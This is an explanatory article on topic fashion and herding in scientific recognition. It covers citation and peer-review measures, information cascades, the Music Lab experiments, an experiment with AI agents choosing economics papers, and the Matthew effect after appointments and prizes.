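# Topic fashion, herding and bandwagon effects in research recognition

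## What recognition is, and how a popular topic can raise it

Topic fashion is the tendency of scientists to crowd into currently popular subjects, and of papers on those subjects to receive more recognition than papers on less popular ones. Recognition means the citations, prizes, and conference or journal acceptances that a research community gives a paper. A topic is a set of papers on one narrow question, much smaller than a field. Analysts usually find topics by grouping papers that cite each other or share vocabulary. A hot topic is one whose number of papers is growing fast compared with the rest of its field.

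Research on hot topics almost certainly draws more recognition. It is less clear how much of the extra recognition comes from better or more useful research and how much from popularity alone. Universities and funders that reward citations need to know, as do the people now building AI systems that carry out research.

### Citations, review scores and acceptance

A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one. Databases such as Web of Science and Semantic Scholar count how many times each paper has been cited. The argument for using these counts is that scholars are expected to credit the work they build on, so a paper with many citations has presumably helped many people. In practice, scholars also cite for other reasons. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, distinguish substantive citations, which acknowledge an intellectual debt, from rhetorical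 ones, which authors add to persuade readers and reviewers, sometimes without reading the work closely.

Rhetorical citing is common. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields how much particular references had influenced their own papers. Respondents reported little or no influence for 54% of the 17,154 citations in the survey. Citation counts still carried some information. The chance that a citation marked a major influence was 6.2% if the cited paper had one citation and 15.6% if it had 1,000.

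Peer review is the other main source of recognition. Before publishing a manuscript, a journal or conference sends it to other researchers in the area, who write comments and usually give a score. In machine learning the leading venues are large annual conferences, including NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). At NeurIPS an area chair weighs the reviews of each paper and recommends a decision, a senior area chair helps settle disagreements, and the program chairs look at borderline and outlying cases. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. Area chairs recommended accepting some papers that reviewers disliked and rejecting some highly rated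 ones after finding flaws that the reviewers had missed.

Reviewers also disagree a good deal. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimated the reliability of scores for 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.327, so about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between papers and the rest from differences between reviewers and other noise. Averaging the scores from the four or so reviewers a paper normally gets raised the reliability to 0.663.

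Nobody can observe research quality directly, so anyone who wants to compare papers has to use an indicator of it, even a rough one, as Traag (2022) explains in *Citation models and research evaluation*. In *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) divide quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and societal value. They argue that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and that no evidence connects citations to the other parts of quality. A heavily cited paper may therefore be useful to many colleagues and still be wrong, or add little that is new.

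Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, found a correlation of only 0.193 between citations and review scores across 15,002 accepted papers, and of roughly 0.09 to 0.10 at NeurIPS. If both measures tracked quality closely, the correlation would be higher. They name the varying popularity of fields as a possible reason, since popularity can move citation counts "regardless of the quality of the work". When they split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation grew stronger in some fields and vanished in others, so differences in popularity between fields explain at most part of the weak correlation.

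Huang and Zhou report a much higher correlation, 0.568, but on just 126 papers from one conference. They picked papers to cover the whole range of scores, whereas Hoepner and colleagues could use only accepted papers, whose scores bunch near the top. That difference probably explains some of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because Huang and Zhou still found a correlation of 0.430 among their 74 accepted papers.

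### Recognition as a training signal

AI systems now propose hypotheses, draft papers and sometimes attempt the whole research process, and someone has to judge the results. A computer can check a proof, but most research has no such automatic test. Hoepner and colleagues point out that expert reviews are slow and expensive, that language models have proved unreliable as substitute reviewers, and that citation counts are easy to collect in bulk. They trained a small model to predict which of two papers would be cited more, and it was right about two times in three from the title and abstract alone. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising papers, also measures a paper's impact by a form of citation count, using 26,707 conference papers.

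Citations can be used to train AI systems as well as to measure research. A recognition-based reward is a training signal that scores an AI system's research by the recognition it gets, or by the recognition a model predicts for it. Developers have already built systems of this kind. Whatever raises recognition then shapes what the system learns to do.

Human science offers a precedent. Traag reviews studies in which researchers planned their projects around journals' impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers), so the indicator influenced what research they did as well as where they submitted it. He connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that scoring well on a measure tends to replace the goal the measure was meant to serve. Evaluation can also work by selection, favouring some kinds of work over others even when no individual responds strategically.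 Training an AI system is a very direct form of selection.

The concern is greatest for neglected problems, which have few researchers relative to their importance. Some questions in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, may be neglected. If popular subjects earn extra recognition whatever the merit of the work, an AI researcher trained on recognition has a reason to avoid neglected questions.

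### Why hot topics attract more recognition

One explanation is that popular topics are more valuable. People may move to a topic because it matters or because a new method has made it tractable, and papers on it may receive more citations because they are more useful to others. If so, recognition reflects value, and a researcher who follows it will work on worthwhile topics.

A popular topic can also raise citation counts simply because more papers are written on it. Every new paper needs references, and most of them go to earlier work on the same subject. A topic that grows quickly therefore produces many later papers that can cite the early ones, even if the early ones were ordinary. *Characterizing the highly cited articles* (2018), summarising earlier studies, notes that hot topics usually receive more citations and that the size of a literature contributes to the count.

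Finally, people herd, meaning they choose what others have chosen because others chose it. In the strictest form of herding, an information cascade, people have good reason to ignore their own evidence and follow the crowd, so later choices add no information. *Do scientists trace hot topics?* (2013) measures how strongly scientists follow popular subjects, and finds the tendency stronger on papers with more authors and somewhat stronger in recent years. That alone doesn't establish herding, since scientists might move towards popular subjects because those subjects are valuable.

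Researchers imitate one another in what they cite as well as in what they study. Nobody can read everything, so they use citation counts to decide what to read, and may then cite what they read. This produces cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, in which past recognition makes further recognition more likely, regardless of quality. When Bao and Teplitskiy simulated this process and let scientists add rhetorical citations, citations spread more evenly and matched quality better, because scientists who cited only what had influenced them kept returning to the same few famous papers. The result comes from a model, but it suggests that choosing what to read by citation count concentrates attention more than padding reference lists does.

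An invented example shows why citation data alone can't decide between these explanations. Suppose researchers published 100 papers on each of two topics in 2020, one hot and one quiet. By 2025, another 1,000 papers have appeared on the hot topic and 500 on the quiet one, and each cites two of the 2020 papers on its own topic. The early papers on the hot topic then average 20 citations (1,000 × 2 ÷ 100), and those on the quiet topic average 10. In real data, citations also rise with topic growth.

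This could have happened in at least three ways. The early papers on the hot topic may have contained a method that worked, and newcomers arrived to use it. Those papers may have been no better than the others, but a funding agency opened a large programme and the newcomers needed something to cite. Or there may have been no better method and no new funding, and people joined because they saw others joining, then cited what others cited. The numbers in the example are the same in all three cases. The usual correction, dividing citations by the field's average, doesn't help tell them apart, because both topics belong to the same field and the ratio stays at two to one.

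The topic premium is the extra recognition a paper gets because of its topic, with quality held equal. Its size depends on why the topic grew. If funding or imitation drove the growth, the hot topic's papers each get a premium of 10 citations. If a better method drove it, the premium is zero, and the citation gap is a fair reward for more useful work.

### Three questions to ask of any case

In the invented example, independent experts who rated the 2020 papers without knowing what happened to them later could distinguish the history in which the method was better from the other two. To separate funding from imitation, we would also need to know something about why the newcomers came. Three questions follow, and they apply equally to an experiment, an episode in the history of science or an indicator.

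1. Did anyone measure quality separately from recognition?
2. Did chance, or some outside event, decide what became popular?
3. How large was the effect?

A paper's quality is hard to measure separately from its citations. Review scores aren't fully independent of citations, because reviewers belong to the same community as the people who later cite the paper, and they know what is in fashion. Authors' own opinions are an alternative. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, authors' rankings of their own submissions separated the papers that became highly cited from the rest better than reviewers' scores did. But an author may rank a paper first because its subject is fashionable, which may also be why others later cite it. Better measures are ones that popularity can't easily influence, such as ratings by people who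 don't know how the paper fared, or a test of whether its results hold up.

An experiment within a survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues shows that a paper's popularity can affect how people judge its quality. They randomly selected about 15% of respondents to see the citation count and rank of the paper they were rating, so any difference in ratings between the two groups must come from seeing this information rather than from the papers. Seeing it lowered ratings of overall quality, significance, generalisability and novelty for papers in the less-cited half of their field, and made no substantial difference for those in the more-cited half. The experiment concerned the standing of single papers, so it doesn't show whether a whole topic's popularity biases raters in the same way.

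Because nobody can randomly assign popularity to real research topics, the next best way to measure its effect is to study an outside event that makes a subject popular for reasons unrelated to the merit of existing papers on it. Such events are rare, and they seldom isolate the effect of popularity, because an event that draws attention to a subject may also make research on it more valuable.

Cause and effect are easy to confuse without chance or an outside event to separate them. Traag discusses a study of the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie International Edition*, in which the editors' decisions predicted later citations. Publication in a prominent journal itself brings readers, so acceptance may have produced some of those citations. They therefore don't prove that the reviewers recognised good work. The same problem arises with conferences, and with topics whenever an accepted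 paper on a popular subject later does well.

The display effect in the survey was modest, between 0.15 and 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings around their average). Teplitskiy and colleagues think this is an underestimate, because the respondents had already cited the papers they were rating and many probably knew roughly how well known those papers were. A scientist with a strong interest in a problem might ignore an advantage of a few per cent for popular topics. But training an AI system repeats the same comparison many thousands of times, so even a small advantage could add up if it always favoured the same topics.

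## The Music Lab experiment and its repeat with AI readers

A subject can become popular for poor reasons even when everyone who takes it up reasons sensibly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, using a model of people who choose one after another. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year and called the result herd behaviour. In both models, each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

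To find out how much chance matters in practice, a researcher needs to start from the same conditions several times and see whether the same things become popular each time. The Music Lab experiments did this with website visitors choosing songs, and a 2026 set of experiments did it with AI agents choosing economics papers to read.

### How two early choices start a cascade

Suppose researchers decide, one at a time, whether to take up a new method that is as likely to be good as bad. Each tries it in private, and a trial gives the right answer two times in three. Each also knows what earlier researchers decided, but not their trial results. A researcher whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own result.

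The first researcher has only her trial to go on, so she follows it. The second can work out her result from her decision. If his trial agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, everyone can work out his result from his decision.

Suppose the first two researchers both adopted the method. A favourable trial is twice as likely with a good method as with a bad one, so two favourable trials make the odds 4 to 1 that the method is good. If the third researcher's trial goes badly, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still favours the method, so he adopts it. He would also have adopted it after a good trial, so his decision gives the fourth researcher no new information. She too starts from odds of 4 to 1 and adopts the method whatever her trial shows, and so does everyone after her. Two early rejections start a cascade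 of rejections in the same way. If the first two researchers disagree, the third starts from even odds.

The first two trials are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases they disagree and the process begins again. So when a cascade starts, the chance that it is wrong is 1/9 ÷ 5/9, or one in five. Cascades also start quickly, since the chance that ten researchers decide without one is (4/9)⁵, or under 2%.

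A researcher who relied on her own trial would be wrong one time in three, so each person does better by copying. The group does worse, because nobody learns from the later trials. If 101 researchers published their results, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times, but in the cascade the 101st researcher still has a one in five chance of being wrong.

That figure depends on what people do when their evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that they toss a coin. An early adoption then reveals less, and their formula puts the chance of a wrong cascade at 2/7, or about 29%, for the same trials. Better evidence makes wrong cascades rarer under both rules. If trials were right 90% of the time, about 1% of cascades would be wrong when people follow their own trial in a tie, and 6% when they toss a coin. But in simulations by Pastine and Pastine,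 more accurate private evidence sometimes fails to make wrong cascades rarer.

Cascades break easily because even a thousand followers add no evidence to the two trials that started one. In the example, one unfavourable trial that everyone can see cuts the odds from 4:1 to 2:1. The next researcher whose own trial goes badly then has balanced evidence and acts on her result. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public evidence would help a group whose private signals are right 75% of the time. The chance that the 1,000th person is in the correct cascade is 81% with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and 98% with ten.

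Their first example was a journal submission. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper has some reason to lean towards rejection, and more reason after two rejections, so a good paper could become unpublishable. Conference reviewers who read one another's comments could herd in a similar way, and organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning have run a trial to look for this. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research that followed, cites evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because people ahead of them in the queue refused them.

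According to the review, agreement alone also doesn't prove that a cascade has occurred. People who could see each other's evidence as well as each other's choices would also end up choosing alike, and they would almost certainly settle on the right option. A crowded research topic could result from either a cascade or shared evidence.

### Songs in parallel worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, reran the history of a small music market, which nobody can do for a research topic. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands. Visitors who played a song had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it. The researchers recruited 14,341 people over two runs of the experiment, mostly from a website popular with teenagers.

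The experimenters randomly placed about a fifth of the participants in an independent group, whose members saw only the names of bands and songs. Everyone else went into one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where a number beside each song showed how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded it. All the counts started at zero, and nobody could see another world's counts. Any difference between the worlds therefore came from chance and from how later visitors responded to it.

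In one run, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, in random order. In the other, 7,192 people saw them in a single column. In the eight worlds of that run, the most downloaded songs were at the top, which made popularity harder to miss.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two songs' shares of all downloads, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song gets every download. They measured unpredictability as the gap between a song's shares in two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs. There was only one independent group, so they split it in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

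Visible counts increased both inequality and unpredictability. In each run, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and songs' shares varied more between worlds than between halves of the independent group. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.19 for the independent group, 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds with the random grid, and 0.45 to 0.56 across those with the sorted column. With the grid, a visitor had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. With the sorted column, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted column, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

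The sorted column showed listeners which songs were popular and also put those songs at the top, where people tend to click. Some of the extra inequality may therefore come from position rather than from beliefs about what others liked. The distinction matters less for scientific papers, because readers who sort search results by citations also see popularity and position combined.

Unlike citation data, Music Lab includes a measure of appeal that popularity couldn't influence. Salganik and colleagues used each song's share of downloads in the independent group. On average, songs with more appeal did better in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The early paper calls the independent group's download share "quality", while Salganik and Watts prefer "appeal" because it records what a particular public likes.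 One acoustic ballad finished in the bottom half in six of the eight sorted worlds, but among an older and more international group it came fifth in one world and sixth in another.

That older group was part of a further experiment in which 2,930 people saw the sorted column. Inequality was about as high as among the teenagers, but unpredictability seemed lower. Salganik and Watts suspect that this was because the older participants played twice as many songs (7.2 each in the worlds with counts, against 3.5 for the teenagers), so good songs were less likely to go unheard. This is plausible, but the experiment had only two such worlds, so there was only one pair to compare. If the explanation is right, people who sample widely are less affected by chance differences in early popularity.

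### Reversing the ranking

The early leads in Music Lab arose by chance and were usually small. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) deliberately inverted the songs' true popularity in some worlds, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded.

The reversed ranking became partly true for most songs, because visitors played and downloaded songs that they wrongly believed were popular. The very best songs still recovered over time, but appeal helped the good and middling songs much less. The link between appeal and popularity grew weaker, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the ranking led them to songs they didn't like.

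*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose the most popular option, but a substantial number choose the one they think best. Their choices raise its count, which persuades others to choose it, and eventually it regains the lead. In laboratory versions of the cascade game, some players keep following their own evidence, and few cascades survive to the end of long games.

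A field experiment suggests that the correction may work better against unfair criticism than against unfair praise. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises the study, in which Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 comments on a discussion website and randomly gave some an extra vote for or against as soon as they appeared. Readers were more likely to vote for comments that had been given a favourable vote. Comments given an unfavourable vote drew more votes against, but also enough extra votes in favour to cancel the effect.

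### AI readers and 114 economics papers

AI systems increasingly help to select research papers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, rebuilt Music Lab with AI agents in place of visitors and research papers in place of songs. The papers were all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published in 2025. Each agent received every title and abstract, in random order and without authors' names, and could choose any number of papers to read in full, including none.

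Chupilkin ran 1,000 agents in ten communities of 100. In five communities, the agents did not see other agents' choices. In the other five, each agent saw how many earlier agents in its own community had chosen each paper. Each agent was a separate call to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had no memory of the others' reasoning.

| Outcome | No counts shown | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
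| Different papers chosen across all five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Different papers chosen in one community, on average | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's selections, on average | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Gini coefficient, on average | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Average difference between two communities | 0.073 | 0.106 |

Agents who saw counts chose 17.2% fewer papers and concentrated on a smaller set. All five communities with counts were more concentrated than any of the five without. The last row of the table shows the share of one community's attention that would have to move to match another's, which was about 7% without counts and 11% with them.

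A shorter reading list could by itself leave more papers unread. Chupilkin tested for this effect by randomly discarding selections until every community had 1,404. The difference in concentration stayed the same. The communities with counts still differed from one another more than the others did, but the gap narrowed to 0.107 versus 0.087. About 40% of the apparent increase in unpredictability therefore came from the shorter lists.

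It isn't clear why the lists were shorter. The agents who saw counts also read a paragraph explaining them, and Chupilkin suggests that either the counts or the mention of a community may have made the model more selective. The first agents in the communities with counts, who saw only zeros, chose two fewer papers on average than their counterparts, but with just five pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

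The agents' overall ranking of the 114 papers was almost the same with and without counts, with a correlation of 0.953. Two features of the experiment make this less reassuring. The ranking pools five communities, so a paper that got lucky in one and unlucky in another would still end up in about the right place. The agents were also copies of one model with nearly the same preferences. They agreed on much before they saw any counts, and one paper was on every agent's list in both conditions. Early choices in a community of copies are likely to resemble later ones, so the counts mostly reinforced existing favourites.

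Early leads gained by chance had some lasting effect, however. In communities with counts, if a paper's selection rate among the first ten agents was ten percentage points higher than its general popularity would predict, its rate among the remaining 90 was about three points higher too. Without counts, an early lead made almost no difference.

### A head start of five selections

In a further experiment, Chupilkin assigned popularity at random. He picked 20 papers of middling appeal, each chosen by 10% to 70% of the independent agents, and created ten pairs of new communities. In one community of each pair, ten of the papers started with five fake selections each and the other ten started with none. In the other community, he swapped the two sets. Ten agents then chose papers in each community, and each choice added to a paper's count.

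The agents chose a paper 14.45% of the time when it started at zero and 60.00% of the time when it started at five. The difference of 45.55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 41.20 to 49.90) can't be due to the papers' merits, because every paper appeared with both starting values. The difference was positive in all ten pairs, and slightly larger among the last five agents than among the first five.

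This is a very large effect, and the design explains some of it. When the first agent arrived, ten papers had a count of five and the other 104 had zero. An agent could reasonably infer that five predecessors had all chosen the same ten papers, a remarkable consensus. Readers rarely see a contrast this sharp in real citation counts, because most papers have some citations. The gap also includes any losses by the papers without a head start, which competed with the others for a place on the list. And because all 20 papers were of middling appeal, the experiment doesn't show whether five planted selections could get agents to choose a paper that almost none of them wanted, or to pass over one that all of them wanted.

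In the cascade model, it makes sense to follow others because each of them has evidence of their own. Copies of one model that read the same abstracts have almost no separate evidence, so five real selections by earlier copies would have given a new agent little information that it couldn't work out for itself. The agents weren't told that the others were copies, so treating the counts as the views of independent readers was a reasonable mistake. But a research system that passes popularity counts between copies could repeat this mistake on a large scale. Other researchers have begun to study whether AI agents also converge on similar ideas when they generate their own.

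Chupilkin tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting. Another model, or a mixture of models with different preferences, might follow the crowd less or more. The study also doesn't measure the papers' quality. The choices of agents who saw no counts show what the model prefers, much as the independent group in Music Lab showed what teenagers liked. Those choices had a correlation of only 0.288 with the papers' citations and 0.044 with their downloads, though the papers had had at most 21 months to gather citations when Chupilkin collected the counts in September 2026.

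### From choosing to citing

Popularity may affect the choice to read a paper differently from the choice to cite it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and separated the decision to play a song from the decision to download it. In their model, visible counts influenced which songs people played but had no material effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had played it. If citing worked in the same way, popularity would influence which papers get read, and authors would then judge for themselves which to cite. That judgement is less reliable for papers than for songs, because a Music Lab visitor had to open a song before downloading it, whereas authors sometimes cite work they have barely read, as the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues suggests.

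Authors have an advantage over the listeners, who had never heard of the bands, because they usually know their own subject well. In the simple cascade model, people with accurate private evidence seldom end up in a wrong cascade. In the same survey, seeing a paper's citation count changed experts' ratings only modestly, whereas planted counts had a large effect on Chupilkin's agents. The two results are not directly comparable, because the experts rated papers and the agents chose between them. Expertise also only partly protects people from following the crowd. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' mistaken choices against their own evidence. Authors also cite papers from neighbouring fields, where their private evidence may be little better than the listeners' opinions of unknown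 bands.

Citations are public, whereas nobody knew what an individual Music Lab visitor had downloaded. Krumme and colleagues conclude that visitors used the download counts as information and were under no social pressure to conform. An author who leaves out a famous paper may have to explain the omission to a reviewer, and one who cites an obscure paper gets little credit for finding it. But publicity can also discourage copying, since an author who relies on a discredited result risks embarrassment. Without an experiment on citing itself, it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

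Choosing a research topic differs even more from choosing a song. A visitor gained nothing when other people downloaded the same song, but a researcher on a crowded topic has more colleagues, shared datasets and, above all, more people who might cite the work. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that a little new evidence can break a cascade, whereas uniform behaviour based on benefits like these becomes more robust as more people join. A topic fashion could therefore last longer than the cascade model implies. An AI researcher rewarded for citations would also benefit from working on a crowded topic, even if its developers hid every popularity count from it.

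Unlike songs, research produces new evidence. A method loses support when other people can't get it to work, and in the cascade model a few such public signals are usually enough to correct a mistake. But in the model these signals arrive regardless of what people choose, while in research they come mostly from the people working on the subject. Researchers who wrongly crowd into a topic therefore generate results that may eventually lead them to leave, but if they wrongly abandon a topic, hardly anybody is left to run the trials that would show it was worth pursuing.

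## Howard Hughes appointments and scientific prizes

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same value. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. One of his examples was the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Someone who just misses a seat may be as good as the last person to get one, but only the member gets the title and the attention that comes with it.

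A prize or a prestigious appointment raises a scientist's standing on a known date without changing the papers already in print. Researchers can therefore follow those papers, or the winner's whole topic, and compare them with similar ones that had no such boost. They use such comparisons because they can't rerun a scientist's career in parallel worlds, as Music Lab did with songs.

### How an early lead grows

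Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, gave the Matthew effect a mathematical form in 1976. In his model, the chance that paper i receives the next citation is proportional to k_i + a, where k_i is its current number of citations. The constant a gives uncited papers some chance of a first citation.

Suppose two equally good papers, A and B, appear on the same day, and a is 1. Each starts with a weight of 0 + 1 = 1, so each has a 50% chance of the first citation. If A gets it, A's weight rises to 2 while B's stays at 1, so A's chance of the next citation is 2/3. A second citation for A would raise that to 3/4, and a third to 4/5. If B gets the second citation instead, the two papers are level again.

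The chance that the first four citations all go to the same paper is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or 40%. If authors chose by tossing a coin, it would be 12.5%. After 100 citations, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, so the chance that one of these two equal papers has at least 75 is about 51%. With coin tosses, it is less than one in a million.

Luck matters less when *a* is larger. If *a* is 10, A's first citation raises its chance of getting the next one only from 50% to 52%. A large *a* represents a field in which authors mostly find papers without looking at citation counts, for example by searching for a subject. Papers may also start with different chances. *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation*, a simulation study, lists a hot topic as one possible source of extra early exposure. In its simulations, small differences in starting exposure were enough to produce highly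 cited papers.

Citation records alone can't confirm Price's rule. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) compares the two-paper case with a model in which nobody copies anybody. In that model, paper A's appeal is a fixed, unobservable probability of receiving each citation, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Every possible sequence of citations is as likely under this model as under Price's rule, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

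Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove the same for a much wider class of models. One influential model of scientific careers assigns each scientist a constant level of ability and attributes the remaining variation in citations to luck. Gelastopoulos and colleagues built a version with no differences in ability, in which early success leads to later success, and it fitted the same records equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, a study that follows citations over time therefore needs evidence from outside the citation record, such as an event that changes one paper's prospects but not another's.

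### What a Howard Hughes appointment did for papers already in print

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a private American foundation that appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators. An appointment lasts five years, is usually renewed at least once, and brings a large research budget. It is also prestigious, because eminent scientists choose the winners.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang used Howard Hughes appointments to test Merton's claim in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2012; final version in *Management Science*, 2014). They tracked 424 investigators appointed between 1984 and 2003, and looked only at papers published before each appointment. An appointment's money and facilities could improve a scientist's later work, but not a paper already in print. If such a paper starts to collect more citations, the change must come from how other people see it or how many notice it.

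The comparison papers came from 2,375 scientists who had won early-career awards in the same areas of biology. For each Howard Hughes investigator's paper, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and the scientist in the same position on the author list. From these they picked the one with the most similar yearly citations up to the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers. The results may not hold for the unmatched papers, which were presumably more unusual.

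The gain was modest. In the published version, it was 12% more citations than expected, according to the MIT News article *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*. Nearly all of it went to recent papers. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear gain in the main comparison, though five-year-old papers showed some in a separate regression. Papers published the year before the appointment received about three more citations than their matches in the following year. The gap then narrowed but lasted for all ten years tracked, adding up to 24 extra citations on top of an average of 68, which would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

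Azoulay and colleagues then split those recent papers, 549 pairs in all, to see which gained most.

| How they split the papers | Extra citations per year, group that gained more | Extra citations per year, group that gained less |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Lower impact: 2.6 | Higher impact: 1.3 |
| Age of the paper's subject terms | Newer: 2.3 | Older: 0.8 |
| Sources the paper cites | More from other fields: 3.5 | More from its own field: 0.9 |
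| Author's citations before the appointment | Fewer: 2.9 | More: 0.3 |

All these papers together gained an average of 1.9 extra citations a year. The estimates of 0.8 and 0.9 are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Younger investigators also gained more than older ones. The pattern fits Merton's idea that readers rely on an author's reputation when the work is hard to judge. A paper in a famous journal already has an endorsement, and a well-known author has little reputation left to gain.

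The result for newer subjects is the most relevant to topic fashion. A subject that has only recently acquired its own vocabulary has few experts and no settled standards, so readers have more reason to judge work by its author's reputation. Many hot topics are new in this sense, although many new subjects never become popular.

When Azoulay and colleagues compared papers written after the appointment and matched only the scientists, the investigators' papers collected about ten more citations each than those of the matched scientists. Requiring the two papers to be in the same journal removed more than a third of that gap. This control may remove some of the real effect, since prestige might help an author get into a better journal, but the result suggests that simple comparisons of famous and less famous scientists overstate the Matthew effect.

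The gain in their main comparison could be too high for another reason. Earlier studies of prizes found that papers by unsuccessful contenders were cited less than expected after someone else won. If that happened to the comparison papers here, part of the gap comes from their lost citations rather than from the investigators' gain.

### Low citation counts and careless reading

Reputation can only influence readers who have some doubt about the work, and citation counts work similarly. In a survey experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, low counts hurt a paper's ratings, while high counts did little to help. This suggests how a small difference in counts could grow.

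When the researchers assumed that the effect changed steadily with a paper's rank, showing citation counts lowered the perceived quality of roughly the bottom 90% of papers. The famous papers' advantage therefore came mainly from lower ratings of the others. Ratings of validity, or whether the work is correct, also fell, but the change was not statistically significant. Readers may treat a citation count as evidence of importance more than of correctness.

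Perceived quality is also correlated with how closely people read. Authors typically knew their highly cited references better than their less cited ones, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale for every tenfold increase in citations. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that a low citation count makes a paper look poor, so readers skim it and it has less chance to influence their work. Random assignment tested only the effect of citation counts on ratings. The link with reading is a correlation, and authors may know famous papers better because those papers are better or because teachers assign them.

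This could put quiet topics at a disadvantage. The survey ranked each paper against its whole field, where papers on crowded topics usually have more citations. A good paper on a quiet topic could rank in the bottom half for that reason alone and look worse. The researchers didn't test this, and the drop in ratings was small, but any database that ranks a field's papers by citations makes the same comparison.

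### Topics after a prize

A prize may draw attention to the winner's subject, or it may drive people away by suggesting that someone has already done the best work there. To find out which is more common, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. *Nature Communications* published their paper, *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, in 2021.

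They took topics from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, and linked a prize to any topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. A topic can therefore count as prizewinning even when the judges were honouring the winner's other work, which probably makes the measured effect of prizes smaller than the real one.

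For each topic, Jin and colleagues chose five others from the same discipline that hadn't won a prize. They matched on six yearly measures over the ten years before the prize:

- the number of papers
- the number of citations
- the citations of the topic's leading scientists
- the number of scientists who continued to publish on it
- the number publishing on it for the first time
- the number of star scientists, meaning the 5% most cited in the discipline

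Before the prize, the prizewinning and matched topics did not differ significantly on any measure in any year. They diverged starting the year after the prize. Ten years on, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers a year than the matched topics and 33% more citations. 55% more of their existing scientists stayed, and 37% more newcomers joined, nearly half of whom were publishing for the first time. The prizewinning topics also had 47% more star scientists.

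Most of the rise in total citations came from growth in the size of the topic. Jin and colleagues estimate that citations per paper on prizewinning topics rose only about 8% relative to matched topics. Papers already in print may have done better, since more later authors could cite them.

Prizes are associated with faster growth on average across thousands of topics, but a prize is a poor guide to how any one topic will grow. About 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew the topics matched to them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

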